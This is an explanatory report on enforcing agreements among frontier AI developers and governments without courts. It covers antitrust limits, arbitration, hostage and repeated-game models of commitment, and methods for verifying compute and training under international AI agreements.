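# How agreements among AI developers and states can be enforced without courts

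## What is being agreed, and why can no court secure it?

AI developers and governments have begun to make promises to one another about how they will build and release advanced AI systems. The developers are the few companies that train the most capable, or "frontier", models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the governments are mainly those of the United States and China. Chip makers such as Nvidia and a few dozen outside organisations that test models also take part. Companies ordinarily keep their contracts partly because a judge can make them pay if they don't. Most promises about frontier AI lack that backing. Some are too vague to sue on, some bind states that accept no court's authority, and in the United States a promise between rivals to slow down may be illegal. Such promises last only if they form a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because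 it is in its own interest, without an outside authority compelling it.

### Three kinds of promise

The promises concern compute, access for outside testers, and timing.

Compute is the specialised chips and datacentres that train and run AI models, and the processing they do. A developer that shares it gives up a scarce input. Suppose a company with a large datacentre promises a smaller laboratory the use of 5,000 chips for six months, and the laboratory promises to share the results of its safety research in return. The laboratory hires staff and designs experiments around those chips, but the company can take them back whenever a commercial training run needs them. Something like this already happens on a small scale. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has disclosed that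 it does not pay for all the computing power it uses on companies' products, and that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Evaluation access is the right of outsiders to test a developer's models or inspect its safety practices. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses what models can do in biology, five business days to test its Astra model before release. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and then, NPR reported, received four days instead of five.

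Promises about timing take several forms. In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps, each conditional on tests, safeguards or an agreed date. Development can also be staged. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a new model before using the results to improve the capabilities of later ones. In a pacing agreement, several developers or states agree to limit how fast AI capabilities advance. The law firm Holland & Knight sketches one possible term, under which a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities unaided at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment checks before its developer trained it further or deployed it. The order of events matters because anyone with enough compute and a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a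 trained model, can run it.

### Verification and enforcement

Verification means finding out whether a party has done what it promised. Enforcement is whatever makes a party lose more than it gains by breaking a promise. In SecureBio's case, verification succeeded, because the evaluator counted the days it got and published the count. But NPR reported no consequences for OpenAI, and no law requires developers to admit outside evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said in the same report that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that protests loudly may get no days next time. Publicity provides a little enforcement, but only if customers, recruits or legislators react to it.

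*Coordinated Pausing*, an older paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause when a model fails, and resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds. It describes four versions of this scheme, with much the same testing but different enforcement. In the first, only public pressure holds a developer to the pause. In the second, participating developers agree among themselves to stop under certain conditions. The third adds a single auditor for all of them, and everyone pauses if any one model fails. The shared auditor would tell rivals more about each other than they could learn alone, but a developer that ignored its finding would be breaking only an agreement, not a law. The law requires the tests and the pause only in the fourth version.

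### Where the promises stand

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist. The signatories disagreed about what those tools should be. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design them voluntarily before the government stepped in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

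Anthropic's chief executive, who had signed the statement, published a fuller plan in September. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
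3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

He called the first step the key to the "verifiability" of any pacing commitment. The word is accurate because the evaluators would discover a breach, but his outline sets no penalty for one.

The first step has gone furthest. Anthropic committed without waiting for others, and six METR researchers have had employee-like access there since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. The second step has become a request for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the speed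 limit would allow a much more capable new model to do only safety work on its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking its word.

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the term his administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence".) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers in the one-page text. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and keep them from hacking other systems, have an internal team check those controls,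 bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

The Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article hostile to the large developers, also found no deadlines and no consequences for non-compliance, and claimed that every signatory already operated all four layers. If that claim is right, compliance with the Accord will be very weak evidence of whether these companies would keep a more burdensome promise. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open that lawmakers may later adopt its measures.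 Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

Agreements between states are at an earlier stage. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in late September, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and left open which incidents would justify using it, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας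 για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

By 11 November the channel was still being set up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as established and said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. The announced terms do not limit what either country may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited by VOA, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

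### Why courts give little help

A court can enforce a promise only if it is binding, and several of these are not. Anthropic's waiting period is the company's own policy, which it does not owe to any other party. The Accord has signatories but, on AI Central's reading, it uses "should" throughout, so a claimant would struggle to point to a duty.

Even if the parties wrote a firmer agreement, a judge could rule on a dispute between states only with their consent. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for such disputes, hears a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and states rarely accept it over security matters. The United States withdrew its general acceptance after Nicaragua sued it in 1984 over its support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, and the United States then vetoed a Security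 Council resolution calling on it to comply. China has no general acceptance in force either, and it holds the same veto. A US–China pacing agreement would therefore come before a judge only if the accused state allowed it, and both governments treat AI as a strategic advantage.

Companies in the same country are subject to its courts, but in the United States those courts may be the main threat to a pacing agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court reads this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints, which it identifies in two ways. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, are illegal per se, meaning that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the court does not examine its actual effects. Under the rule of reason, which covers other restraints,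 a court examines the restraint, its history and the reasons for it, and weighs its benefits to competition against its harms.

The test a court chose would probably decide the case. An agreement among rivals to advance more slowly resembles a limit on output. Holland & Knight expects that if a court classed the agreement as a bare restriction of that kind, even a compelling safety justification would not save it. The firm thinks a court would treat companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable.

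Even the rule of reason may offer developers little protection. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected public safety as a reason for suppressing competition. One of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) drew on that case to argue that agencies cannot properly offset harm to competition with other benefits. On this view, developers would have to show that going slower was good for competition, which is much harder than showing that it improved safety.

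The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the antitrust authorities is liable for actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. A joint testing programme could plausibly qualify, but an agreement by developers to hold back their own separate products fits the Act much less easily. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial.

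AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who suspects the large developers of using safety to keep competitors out. The acting head of antitrust at the Department of Justice was more welcoming and offered to meet with any laboratory that has a concrete concern. Most of the specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Chamber is a business lobby and its panel was neither large nor random, but the officials' public remarks are consistent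 with the panel's views. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, guidance governs only how the agencies use their own discretion, so private plaintiffs can still sue.

Developers cannot escape antitrust law by enforcing their agreements without courts. No judge will order a company to honour an illegal agreement, and a prosecutor would see a private penalty for breaking one, such as a deposit that a company forfeits by training too early, as a way to enforce a cartel. The law does allow a company to decide alone to go slower, and embedded evaluators require no agreement between competitors.

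Even if a contract were lawful and binding, litigation could be too slow to enforce it. A civil case in the US federal courts commonly takes two years or more to reach trial. The promises cover much shorter periods. SecureBio had four days, Anthropic's wait lasts 14 days, and the proposed statutory wait would begin at 60 to 90 days. Judges can issue injunctions much sooner than a trial, but the claimant must first show that a breach is likely, often with evidence held in the defendant's own systems. Proceedings are also public by default. Judges can seal documents, but a developer may still prefer to let a breach pass rather than reveal its training methods to a rival's lawyers.

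The remedies for a breach are also limited. Damages compensate a claimant for a loss that it can prove, and a rival may find it hard to prove how much it lost because a model was trained three months early. The public, which bears much of the risk, is not a party to the contract. Regulators can sometimes go further than damages. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-app company that had misled users about its use of facial recognition, to delete models it had built with their pictures. Such an order works on weights that the defendant still controls, but it does not recall a leaked copy or erase what the engineers learned from training the model.

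### Where courts still help

Courts are most useful where a legislature has turned the promise into a legal duty. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York have both passed laws requiring frontier developers to test their models and publish safety frameworks and summaries of the results. A state can sue a company for not publishing a framework, even if the company never agreed to write one. It is harder to compel companies to make these documents good. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined company would find hard to game.

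The law that Amodei outlined in November would go well beyond publication. It would let regulators block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and leave developers liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Its prospects are uncertain. Some legislators want a ban on superintelligent AI instead, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, and Punto Informatico notes that Trump could veto whatever a new Congress passed.

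Voluntary promises can also acquire some legal weight through consumer protection law. US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC has for years brought cases against firms that broke their own published privacy policies. A developer that advertised a safety practice and did not follow it might face a similar claim, but only if the statement was specific enough to be false and mattered to customers.

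Private contracts work best for compute. Chips have a rental price, so if a supplier withdraws capacity it has sold, a court can award the cost of renting the same capacity elsewhere. Such an award helps less when every datacentre is full. If evaluators had the bargaining power, they could also insist on a contract that sets a number of testing days and a fee for each missing day.

Arbitration, in which the parties appoint a private judge, addresses some of the complaints about litigation. The hearing can stay confidential, the arbitrator can be a specialist, and a decision can come within weeks if the contract provides for it. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries, including the United States and China, enforce arbitration awards made abroad. They may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with their own public policy, and would have grounds to refuse one that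 upheld an illegal agreement between competitors.

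## What makes a promise worth keeping without a court?

Arbitration still needs a court to collect the award from a loser who refuses to pay. In *Contract Law and the State of Nature*, Kronman (1985) asked how people could make contracts in a "state of nature", the philosophers' term for life without government. States deal with one another in roughly that condition, and so do companies whose promises no judge will enforce.

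Economists and legal scholars have described several answers, which the building of a house can illustrate. *The Economics of Contract*, a textbook chapter on law and economics, gives the example of an owner who hires a builder for $100,000 in a world without enforceable contracts. If the owner pays in advance, the builder may disappear with the money. If the builder waits until the end to be paid, the owner may demand a discount, because the house stands on the owner's land and the builder can only accept or tear it down. They can try staged exchange, in which each side takes its next step only after the other has completed its last one, so the owner pays as the walls go up. But the builder can stop when the house is three-quarters finished and ask for more money, knowing that a replacement would struggle to work out what remained to be done.

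Other arrangements give the parties something to lose. A builder who hopes for more work from the same owner has a reason to finish, and so does one who cares about his reputation with anyone the owner might talk to. The builder could also pledge a hostage, which is something a party values and loses if it breaks its promise, whether or not the holder can use it. A hostage is called a bond if it is money or another asset that is also valuable to whoever receives it on forfeiture. A lender's collateral is a familiar example of a bond.

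The parties can also remove the opportunity to cheat or the reason to do so. Custody removes the opportunity by giving control of an asset to someone other than the party that wants to use it, as when a neighbour keeps the keys to the finished house until the owner has paid. The two parties can remove the reason by merging their interests, for example by owning the house jointly and sharing the proceeds when they sell it.

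### The Trust Game

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) compares such arrangements using a standard model called the Trust Game. One party decides whether to rely on another's promise. If it does, the promisor decides whether to keep the promise. The promisor gets T for breaking it, R for keeping it and P if there is no deal, with T > R > P. Compared with no deal, the relying party is better off if the promise is kept and worse off if it is broken.

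Suppose a company promises a laboratory 5,000 chips for six months in return for safety research, and the laboratory must hand over its research first. The figures below are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

| Outcome | Company | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 40 (P) | 40 |
| Laboratory shares research, company supplies chips | 60 (R) | 60 |
| Laboratory shares research, company withholds chips | 100 (T) | 10 |

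The laboratory can predict that the company will keep the chips once it has the research, because the company gets 100 by using them for its own training runs and only 60 by supplying them. That would leave the laboratory with 10, and it has 40 without a deal, so it does not share the research. Both stay at 40, although each could have had 60. Verbal assurances make no difference, because a company that intended to withhold the chips would give the same ones. Raub describes the game as a one-sided version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since only one party has the chance to profit by cheating. Here, having that chance leaves the company 20 worse off than it would be under an honest deal.

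### Why a party would post a hostage

Raub then adds a move at the start. Before the laboratory decides anything, the company may pledge a hostage, which it loses only if the laboratory shares its research and the company then withholds the chips. Call the hostage's value to the company K. A breach now yields T − K, while performance still yields R, so the company performs if

R > T − K, which is the same as K > T − R.

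In the illustration, the company gets 100 from a breach and 60 from supplying the chips, so the hostage has to be worth more than 40. If it is worth 41, a breach leaves the company with 59, and supplying the chips pays better. The laboratory can see this too, so it shares the research. At the outset, the company therefore chooses between 60 with a hostage and 40 without one. It posts the hostage voluntarily, because the pledge costs nothing if the company keeps its word.

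In a more extreme example from Thomas Schelling, retold by Raub, a kidnapper has lost her nerve and wants to free her prisoner, but fears he will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but she has no reason to believe him. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something he could be blackmailed over, or commit such an act in front of her. He would give her this power over him because she would otherwise keep him locked up.

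The hostage must be worth more than the promisor would gain by cheating, which can differ greatly from the loss that a court's damages would cover. Here a breach costs the laboratory 50 compared with performance, so full damages would also deter the company. If the company stood to get 150 from a breach instead of 100, damages of 50 would no longer be enough, and the hostage would have to be worth more than 90. Courts tend to resist terms that set a payment so far above the loss. According to *The Economics of Contract*, they enforce an agreed sum for breach if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but may refuse if it looks like a penalty. If a third party already holds the pledge, the victim doesn't have to ask a court to collect it, although the promisor might still sue to get it back.

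Weaker parties can have their own reasons to post hostages, though lawyers have often seen franchise contracts as a case of the strong extracting them from the weak. A franchisor may, for instance, insist that a restaurant operator rent its site from the franchisor on a short lease, so that an operator who lets quality slip loses the site and what he has spent on it. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) imagines that the inventor of the franchise instead sells the territories outright and leaves. Because customers travel, each operator can save money by cutting quality while the damage to the brand falls mostly on the others. The operators would then have reason to hire the inventor back as an inspector and to post hostages themselves. Frontier developers are in a similar position to the extent that one company's accident would bring regulation or public anger on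 all of them, though they compete with one another far more directly than restaurants in separate territories do.

The hostage condition assumes that the company always loses its pledge if it breaches and never loses it otherwise. If some breaches go undetected, the pledge has to be larger.

### When the parties expect to deal again

The company and the laboratory may not need a hostage if they expect to make the same exchange many times. Suppose that the laboratory shares research every round until the company first withholds chips, and never again after that. Let w be the company's weight on the future, meaning what a dollar in the next round is worth to it compared with a dollar now. Keeping the promise in every round is worth

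R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

Breaking it now brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + wP/(1 − w).

Setting the first sum at least equal to the second and multiplying both by (1 − w) gives R ≥ T − w(T − P), so the company keeps its promise if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the illustration, this threshold is 40/60, or about 0.67. A company that breaches gains 40 today but loses 20 in every later round. If w is 0.5, the later losses are worth a total of only 20 today, so the company cheats, but if w is 0.9, they are worth 180 and it keeps its promise.

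Even a profitable company may fall short of a weight of 0.67, because w reflects both its patience and the chance that another round takes place. If the company values money six months from now at 95 per cent of money today, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the laboratory will still have research worth buying, then w is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. This is below 0.67, so the promise fails. The derivation also holds the payoffs constant from round to round. If the gain from breach grows, a weight that was once sufficient can become too small.

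A known end date makes cooperation even harder to sustain. Suppose both sides know that the tenth exchange is the last. The company will cheat in the tenth because it has nothing further to lose, so the laboratory will not share research in that round. With no cooperation left to protect in the tenth, the company will cheat in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, so cooperation fails from the first. Lester Telser, whose theory of self-enforcing agreements Williamson discusses, therefore assumed that nobody knows when the series will end. A hostage does not depend on this assumption and can secure even a single exchange.

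The punishment is also weaker when a cheat can do well elsewhere. In the illustration, a company that loses the laboratory falls back to 40. If it could find another supplier of safety research and make 55 a round, the required weight would rise to 40/45, or 0.89. Kranton (1996), in *Reciprocal Exchange*, models this effect with people who either trade favours with a partner they know or buy from strangers in a market. As the market grows, losing a partner matters less and reciprocal exchange becomes harder to enforce. But if enough people trade favours, goods remain hard to find in the market, and the favours persist even where a market would serve everyone better. She uses the model to explain why the !Kung of southern Africa gave up reciprocal exchange when they encountered the market economy of Botswana. The case fits the model, but she points out that the market also brought new goods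 that made the old exchanges less attractive, so weaker punishment may be only part of the reason.

Reputation, by contrast, adds to what a cheat loses. *The Economics of Contract* reports that diamond merchants in New York routinely exchanged large sums for envelopes of stones they had not inspected. Most were Orthodox Jews whose religion forbade them to sue each other. A merchant who felt cheated went to a respected rabbi, and if the other merchant ignored the ruling, nobody in the trade would deal with him again. The rabbi had no power to collect a debt, but his ruling let other merchants know who was at fault without investigating. Reputation often lacks such a trusted judge. A homeowner who refuses to pay a builder, for example, can usually list complaints about the work, and outsiders can't easily tell who cheated whom.

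Suppose the company has the same arrangement with four laboratories, and all four would leave if it cheated one. It would still gain 40 by cheating one, but would now lose 80 in every later round, so the required weight drops to 40/120, or 0.33. If the company can cheat all four at once, however, it gains 160, and the required weight returns to 0.67.

The parties can also combine a hostage with the prospect of future business. With w at 0.5, the company would gain 40 by breaking its promise and lose 20 in future business. A hostage worth more than 20 would cover the difference, whereas a single exchange would require one worth more than 40.

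### What the pledge is worth to each side

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applied the idea of hostages to ordinary commerce, and Williamson's later book sets out the model in detail. In the model, a customer orders a product that the supplier can make cheaply only with equipment that has no other use. After the supplier buys the equipment, the customer learns the price the product will sell for and decides whether to confirm or cancel the order. A datacentre operator that fits out a building to one laboratory's design takes a risk similar to the supplier's.

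To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the product's resale value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The supplier spends $15 on equipment for each unit ordered and another $20 to produce each unit confirmed. If the customer pays only for confirmed orders, the supplier must charge $50 to break even, and the customer cancels half the time. If the customer also pledges $15, which goes to the supplier on cancellation, the break-even price falls to $35. The customer then confirms whenever the product will fetch more than $20, because cancelling would forfeit the pledge, and its expected gain rises from $12.50 to $17. The supplier breaks even in both cases, so the customer, which posted the hostage, receives the whole benefit. This gives a second reason to post a hostage, because doing so can secure better terms in a deal that would have gone ahead anyway.

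Williamson separates the hostage's value to the giver, h, from its value to the holder, αh, where α lies between 0 and 1. The value to the giver deters a breach, while the value to the holder compensates the holder if a breach happens. In the supplier's case, α has to be 1 because the low price depends on the supplier recovering the full cost of its equipment, so cash would seem to be the ideal hostage.

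A valuable pledge tempts its holder to abuse it. Williamson's supplier might keep to the letter of the contract but cooperate so badly that the customer pulls out. It might also claim to have bought $15 of equipment, buy less, and use a technicality to keep the money. Even an honest supplier can use its position to haggle, because no contract covers everything that can happen. The chip deal has the same weakness. If the laboratory itself holds a cash bond of 41, it ends with 60 if the company performs and it returns the bond, but with 101 if it invents a breach and keeps the bond.

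A hostage worth 41 to the company and nothing to the laboratory removes that temptation. Williamson gives the example of a king who is known to cherish his two daughters equally. If he must give one as a hostage, he should offer the ugly one, because her captors have less reason to keep her. The example depends on his equal affection, which means he would suffer just as much from losing either. Parisi (2017), in *U*, a chapter of his dictionary of law and economics, reserves the word "hostage" for pledges that are worth little or nothing to the holder, and contrasts them with collateral, which both sides generally value equally. He also points out that hostages often have no market price, so the holder may be unable to tell what the pledge is worth to the giver, who has every reason to exaggerate.

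Cash can still work if neither party holds it. *The Economics of Contract* describes an arrangement in which each side posts a bond with a third party both trust, and forfeits the bond if the third party decides that side broke the agreement. Because both sides post bonds, this also works when either side could cheat, whereas in the Trust Game only one can.

### Costs, accidents and signals

In Raub's simple model, a promisor would be willing to pledge something of unlimited value because it never expects to lose the pledge. Real pledges are rarely that large, and Raub extends the model to explain why.

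Posting a hostage has transaction costs. The parties have to negotiate the arrangement and pay someone to run it. The promisor cannot use the asset while it is pledged, and may lose the freedom to respond to changed circumstances. It bears these costs even if it keeps its promise, so they have to be smaller than R − P, its gain from the deal. In the illustration that gain is 20, so if arranging the pledge costs the company 25, it is better off with no deal.

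Accidents limit how large the hostage can be. In the extended model, the promisor also loses the hostage if things go wrong through no fault of its own. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a fire or a power failure makes the chips unavailable. A hostage of 200 would then cost an honest company 20 on average, which is all it stood to gain. The minimum hostage also rises slightly, to about 44, because even an honest company might lose it. The workable range is therefore about 44 to 200, ignoring transaction costs and the company's other losses from the accident. False alarms, in which a party that complied is found in breach, narrow the range in the same way.

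Accidents also explain when compensation matters. With a 10 per cent chance of ending up with 10, the laboratory can still expect 55 from the deal. That is more than the 40 it gets by refusing, so it will take part even if the hostage is worthless to it. But if losing the chips halfway through would bankrupt a larger project and leave the laboratory at −200, its expected payoff falls to 34, and it will refuse unless it receives at least 60 when things go wrong. A cash bond of 60 would satisfy both sides, but a keepsake worth 60 only to the company would not compensate the laboratory. The experiments that Raub reviews suggest that compensation has a strong effect on whether people trust, so actual negotiators may ask for it even where the model implies they don't need it.

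A hostage can also carry information. Raub supposes that some promisors are unreliable, while others have no opportunity to cheat, and that the relying party cannot tell them apart. His example is a professor whose university invests in assistants and equipment for him, but who could use the post as a stepping stone to a better offer. Buying a house nearby would weaken his bargaining position if he had another offer in prospect, so the purchase is less of a sacrifice if he has none. The university can therefore treat the purchase as evidence that he has no such offer, even though it has no claim on the house.

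A pledge can work as a signal of this kind even if it is too small to deter anyone. Suppose the hostage is worth only 10, and posting it costs 5 for a company with no other use for the chips and 55 for one that is planning a training run on them. The gap might arise if posting meant wiring the chips into a separate cluster that would take months to reconnect. The company with no other use for them posts and ends with 55, which is more than 40. The other would get 100 − 10 − 55 = 35 by posting and then cheating, which is less than 40, so it does not post. The laboratory can therefore trust any company that posts. Raub's model requires that posting cost the reliable party less. If both kinds of company face the same cost, a pledge can still bind them, but the laboratory cannot tell from it which kind it is dealing with.

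### Removing the temptation

Custody and common ownership do not require a pledge. If an independent datacentre operator keeps control of the chips until the six months are over, the company cannot choose the outcome worth 100, but the laboratory has to trust the operator instead.

If one owner held both the company and the laboratory, the opportunity would remain, but that owner would bear the loss. The owner would supply the chips because the combined total is 120 if they arrive and 110 if they don't. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argued that the case for putting two businesses under one owner grows stronger the more they depend on each other's specialised assets.

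A partial stake is much less effective. If the company owned a share s of the laboratory, it would gain 60 + 60s by keeping its promise and 100 + 10s by breaking it, so it would keep the promise only if s were greater than 0.8. The minority stakes that technology companies often hold in AI laboratories would be far too small in this example. Antitrust authorities would closely examine full mergers between leading developers, and merging is barely an option for rival governments.

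## Who decides that a promise was broken, and who carries out the penalty?

The hostage condition K > T − R assumes that the promisor loses its pledge if, and only if, it breaches the agreement. In practice, inspectors miss some breaches and accuse some parties that complied, and the people who could impose a penalty sometimes decide not to.

Let p be the probability that a party that breaks its promise suffers the penalty. Let q be the probability that a party that keeps its promise suffers the penalty anyway, through a false alarm. A promisor that has pledged a hostage worth K can then expect R − qK if it keeps its word and T − pK if it doesn't. It keeps its word if

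(p − q)K ≥ T − R,

and it joins the deal in the first place only if

R − qK ≥ P.

In the example of the company that promises chips to a laboratory, T is 100, R is 60 and P is 40. Suppose inspectors catch 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest companies. The first condition becomes 0.75K ≥ 40, so the hostage must be worth at least about 53. The second becomes 0.05K ≤ 20, so it can be worth at most 400. An honest company will want a hostage near the bottom of that range, where it loses an average of 2.7 to false alarms, compared with 20 at the top.

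Some inspectors are too poor for any pledge to work. The two conditions are compatible only if

p/q ≥ (T − P)/(R − P).

The right-hand side is 60/20 here, so a company that cheats must be at least three times as likely to suffer the penalty as an honest one. An inspector who catches only 30 per cent of breaches can still support the deal if the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent and the hostage is worth between 160 and 400. No hostage would work if the inspector caught 80 per cent of breaches but also accused 30 per cent of honest companies, because deterrence would need a hostage of at least 80 and an honest company would refuse to post more than 67. The required ratio rises with the gain from cheating, and would be 5.5 if the company could get 150 by keeping the chips.

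How much extra checks improve verification depends on how negotiators combine the results. Suppose two independent tests each flag 90 per cent of cheats and 20 per cent of honest companies. If the penalty requires failing both tests, the chance of penalising a cheat (p) is 0.81 and the chance of penalising an honest company (q) is 0.04, a ratio of about 20. If failing either test is enough, p rises to 0.99 but q rises to 0.36, and the ratio drops to 2.75, which is too low for the deal to hold. Frequent checks also make wrongful findings more likely. A six-month agreement with a report every two weeks produces 13 reports, and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on each gives an honest company a 49 per cent chance of at least one wrongful finding. To keep that chance at 5 per cent over the whole period, the rate per report would have to be about 0.4 per cent.

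### What inspectors can establish today

An inspector of an AI agreement may need to know where the chips are, what they have been used for, and whether the model that evaluators tested is the one the developer uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews methods for checking all three, assuming that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat.

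The location of chips is the easiest thing to check. Inspectors could start visiting datacentres now to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The difficulty is political, because a government has to let the inspectors in. In a less intrusive method, servers at known locations would send signals to each chip and time its replies to work out the farthest away it could be. This would require chips with much better protection against tampering.

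Training is harder to check. One approach is compute accounting, in which a datacentre keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors re-run a sample of the work to confirm the register, and both sides calculate whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough to hide a forbidden training run. The re-running has to happen in a datacentre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and the United States and China have no such datacentre. Another approach limits the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow links out of it. They wouldn't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only small changes to existing technology, although advances in spreading a training run across many sites would make the limits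 less effective.

Rules that limit training compute still depend on what developers report about themselves. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say this is because there is no technical method for verifying training. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could in principle prove the size of a training run while keeping the model secret.

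An inspector evaluating a model first has to know that it is the real one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a sealed part of the chip that executes only code both sides have approved, though present chips may not withstand an attack by a state. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) addressed a commercial version of the problem, in which a provider charges for one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. Their method audits a small share of requests cryptographically and slows the service by less than 1 per cent. If an auditor checked one request in 1,000 at random and each check were certain to reveal a substitution, a provider that substituted the model on 3,000 requests would be caught 95 per cent of the time. But even if the model is the real one, the test may not measure the right thing, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluations as still in its early stages.

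*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, sorts the methods into six largely independent layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. States could use the human layers almost immediately, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers could eventually give much stronger assurance, but a determined state could probably get around them until engineers make substantial progress. A negotiator therefore has no reliable p or q to put into the formula for any of the six. Other designs are at a similar stage. *A system overview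 for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out an architecture for critics to look for flaws in on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing in research now would lower the cost of later agreements and ease security worries. He still expects detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political resistance, regardless of the technology.

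Even a good inspection can fail to settle whether a promise was broken if the rule is vague. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that laws now attach duties to compute thresholds without settling how to count compute. If a rule doesn't specify whether an abandoned training run counts towards the total, for example, two honest accountants can reach different answers. This ambiguity raises q as well as lowering p, because a company may exceed a limit it sincerely believes it has stayed within. Casper and colleagues also want accounting standards that don't discourage developers from spending compute on reducing risks.

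### Counting compute by purpose

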